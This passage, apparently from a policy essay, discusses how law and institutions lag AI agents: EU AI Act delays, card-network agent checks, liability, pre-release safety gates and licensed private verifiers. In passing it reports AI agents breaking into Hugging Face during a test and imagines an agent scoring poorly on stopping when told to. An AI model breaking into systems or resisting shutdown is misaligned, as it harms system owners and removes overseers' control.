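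| Guardrail | Proposal | Rule or standard | Use | Consequence for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk AI | April 2021 | Law in force August 2024 | Duties start December 2027 or August 2028 | None until then |
| EU product liability for software | September 2022 | Directive adopted October 2024 | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Lawsuits |
| New York City's hiring audits | February 2020 | Law passed in 2021 | July 2023 | Fines, but the state's auditors called enforcement ineffective |
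| Card networks' checks on agents | 2025 | Specifications published, still changing | Live in Europe by July 2026 | A network can refuse the agent |
| AP2's signed mandates | September 2025 | Early version | No public count | None |
| NIST's work on agent identity | February 2026 | General guidance in October 2026, no standard | Voluntary | None |
| Registry for agents | August 2026 | None | None | None |

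The EU originally planned to apply the AI Act's high-risk duties in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. It postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to follow weren't ready. Member states gave the postponement final approval on 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the first deadline.

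This delay is the strongest evidence that law is falling behind, though companies that had to comply without a standard might have produced little except paperwork. The EU has also shown that it can react to a surprise. It added rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, and they began to apply in August 2025, less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Keeping to the original dates wouldn't have solved the problem for agents. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that lawmakers wrote the Act before agents were in wide use. Its rules work best when a system has clear limits at deployment, its risks stay fairly stable, and its developers and users have separate roles. An agent that picks up new tools and tasks after deployment makes all three conditions harder to meet. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but its main duties apply only if their use is on the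 high-risk list or they form part of certain regulated products.

Payment companies have moved much faster, partly because they already control who can use their networks. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that Visa's live agent payments in Europe involve more than 30 card issuers and merchants, that all of Mastercard's European issuers can now handle agent payments, and that Mastercard lets only registered agents transact. But registration with a card network doesn't provide legally recognised proof, valid outside that network, of who the agent acts for and what they authorised. Birch hopes that Europe's digital identity system can supply that proof. The EU adopted the first law behind that system in July 2014 and applied it two years later, so some of the slow legal work is already done.

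Even where a scheme exists, few purchases may go through it. In Forter's data, only 20% of agent orders in the week of 23 November used a commerce protocol, a standard way for an agent and a shop to complete a sale. The other 80% presumably went through ordinary checkout pages meant for people. The share protected by a signed mandate may be even lower than 20%, because a commerce protocol doesn't have to include one.

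NIST is at an earlier stage, and the Senate bill that would direct it to work on standards for agents was introduced only in July. Even a finished NIST standard would normally be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

### The case that institutions have time

The best-known argument for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from getting those products adopted across the economy. Invention can be fast, but a hospital or bank still has to redesign its work, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for almost 40 years, until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but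 for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor think caution slows the dangerous uses most, because when an error could do more harm, a sensible organisation tests more and a regulator is more likely to be watching already. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, which is broadly consistent with this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand many kinds of failure, over restricting who can build powerful AI.

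In a September 2025 follow-up, they explained that "normal" didn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. That November they published a list of points on which they agreed with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and reporting, and both agreed that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon. The case for patience therefore depends on that not happening in the next few years.

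Much of the 2026 evidence fits their account. The executives' 1.5 hours of AI use is about 4% of a 40-hour week. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of businesses surveyed by the Census Bureau over the winter said AI had not changed their total employment.

Other facts count against them. Businesses' adoption of AI exceeded their own expectations by 2.3 percentage points in six months, and Muse gained millions of users without any company having to redesign its work. More seriously, an agent can do a great deal of damage before most people have adopted it, because slow adoption limits how many organisations can have an accident but not how large the first one is. Knight Capital lost over $460 million through its own faulty software. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models involved had not even been released.

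### Does law always trail technology?

Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Ali, 2026) traces this idea to work by Marchant and colleagues and to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, lawmakers could easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is hard.

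Agents' use of ordinary logins is a small example. In 2024, a rule requiring every purchasing agent to have its own credential would have disrupted almost no one, because hardly anyone had such an agent, but few lawmakers would have seen a reason for it. If millions of people come to rely on agents that log in as their owners, the same rule will break products that voters like.

Agents may widen the gap because they can spread as fast as software and act faster than people. A car maker needs years to put a million cars on the road, which gives regulators time to count the crashes, but a developer can update a million agents overnight. Blycha and colleagues add that courts rule on an agent's conduct slowly and after the fact, through processes unconnected to the systems in which the agent acted. By the time a judge rules on a purchasing agent's mistake, the vendor may have replaced the model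 several times.

Some institutions reacted quickly. Card networks had agent checks running within about a year, and banks rewrote their terms before many customers had agents. US stock exchanges began a trial of trading pauses for individual shares five weeks after the Flash Crash. Speed seems to depend less on the technology than on whether one organisation can act alone and whether it stands to lose money. The banks' new terms show that a quick reaction may protect the institution and leave its customers worse off.

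Existing law already covers some harms from AI. Air Canada lost its chatbot case under ordinary negligence rules, and American cardholders already have protection against unauthorised charges. The pacing problem is most serious where existing rules don't resolve a case, such as when agents from five companies contribute to one loss.

### Making the rules run at an agent's speed

Blycha and colleagues want to tackle the delay by having software check each action an agent takes against the law in force at that moment. Suppose a government lowered the limit on orders an agent may place without human approval from $5,000 to $1,000, starting on 1 July. Today, thousands of companies would have to hear about the change, interpret it and update their software. Under the proposed system, the new limit would apply to every registered agent's orders from 1 July, preventing breaches that would otherwise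 reach a court two years later.

This would speed up applying the law but not making it. A legislature would still need to agree on the $1,000 limit, and someone would need to write it in a form that software can test, which is easy for a number but hard for a standard such as "reasonable care". Blycha and colleagues list drafting law as software among the limits of their design. The system also needs a registry, supporting laws and enough participants, so it faces the same delays it is meant to reduce.

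### Pay for checks, or wait for them?

Catalini and colleagues conclude that governments should make checking AI work cheaper and carelessness more expensive. Governments could invest in tools that monitor AI's output and make companies liable for the mistakes they let through. Murray reports that Catalini thinks attempts to limit AI to helping people, instead of replacing them, are unlikely to survive competitive pressure.

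Liability is attractive because no official has to predict which uses will be dangerous. A company that can check its agents cheaply could expand at once, while one that can't would face a high insurance premium or the risk of a ruinous lawsuit. But liability also has trouble keeping pace with deployment. Insurers have too few claims to set accurate prices, and the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive in 2025 after three years without agreement. Until what companies pay for harm roughly matches the damage, they have little reason to slow down.

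Others would require guardrails before deployment. The usual model is medicine, where since 1962 American drug makers have had to show that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before selling it. The best argument for this approach is that slow progress on guardrails would then hurt the companies waiting to deploy agents, rather than the victims of those agents, and the companies have the engineers and money to speed up that work.

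Amin and colleagues propose gates that automatically stop a release if it fails any essential test. Suppose an agent scores 95 out of 100 for accuracy, 95 for privacy and 40 for stopping when told to. Its average is about 77, so it would pass a test requiring an average of 70, but a gate requiring at least 60 in every category would block it. This removes the temptation to trade safety against performance. However, somebody has to choose the tests and thresholds. The review of 130 studies by Amin and colleagues also supports their complaint about weak oversight better than it supports this remedy.

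Supporters of waiting have to explain how it would work for general-purpose software. A drug maker tests one drug for one condition, but the same AI model may order stock and answer job applicants. A rule might also miss most of the agents it was meant to cover, since 80% of agent orders in Forter's data didn't use a commerce protocol. The AI Act was supposed to make providers complete checks on high-risk systems before selling them, but when the standards were late, the EU postponed the deadline and let deployment continue.

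Waiting is easier to enforce for particular actions than for whole products. Bank of America's demand for human approval, for example, makes agents wait only when money leaves an account, and the ID checks that Hadfield and colleagues propose for high-risk actions would work similarly. Murray advises companies to expand automation only as fast as they can trust it. This is also a form of waiting, but each company judges its own readiness.

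### Licensed private verifiers

If governments are too slow to check agents and companies are too biased to check their own, a third possibility is to license private firms to do it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a related idea, independent verification organisations. For purchasing agents, a scheme of this kind could work as follows:

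1. The legislature sets an outcome, for example that no more than one order in 10,000 may fall outside an agent's mandate.
2. A public agency licenses verifiers that have the necessary expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
3. A software vendor chooses a verifier and pays it to test the agent, monitor it after release and repeat the tests when the agent changes.
4. The agency checks the verifiers' work and withdraws the licence of any whose clients keep missing the target.

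The legislature would only have to agree on the outcome, which might stay the same for years, while verifiers could change their tests within weeks and would compete to find cheaper ways of testing. In Hadfield and Clark's version, companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would instead have made certification voluntary and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. It did not become law that year.

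Fathom's *The Missing Layer* reports that legislation to establish verification organisations has "advanced" in Virginia and Connecticut. A bill can advance through a committee or one chamber and still fail, so this suggests interest but doesn't show that either state has a working system. Fathom also acknowledges that the necessary infrastructure doesn't yet exist at scale.

People Fathom interviewed in health care, property and AI evaluation describe what is missing. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, says that companies have no standard way to vet an evaluator, no shared definition of independence, and no legal protection for evaluators who report bad news. Dave Garland, an investor in property technology, complains that vendors buy badges after carefully limited demonstrations. He adds that they cite the underlying model's reputation as proof that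 their own product is safe, even though the software they built around it may be at fault. Fathom campaigns for verifiers, so its choice of interviews isn't neutral, but TRUSTe's unreliable privacy seals show that the problem is real.

Licensing verifiers could make the problem worse, because a vendor that can choose its verifier has a reason to choose a lenient one. Suppose a verifier has 40 clients who each pay $50,000 a year, and strict testing would drive away ten of them, costing it $500,000 a year. If its licence is worth $4 million in future profits and leniency carries a 5% chance each year of losing it, the expected cost of leniency is only $200,000 a year. The licensing agency would have to raise that chance above 12.5% before strict testing became more profitable.

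A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this danger is serious but better rules can reduce it. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

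A legislature could write the same rules into a licensing scheme for AI verifiers, though vendors would lose the power to choose their own verifier. Repeating the measurements would be harder. The second team in Gujarat could climb the same chimney and measure again, but an agency rechecking a purchasing agent would need last month's orders and the mandates that authorized them, which the retailer may not have kept.
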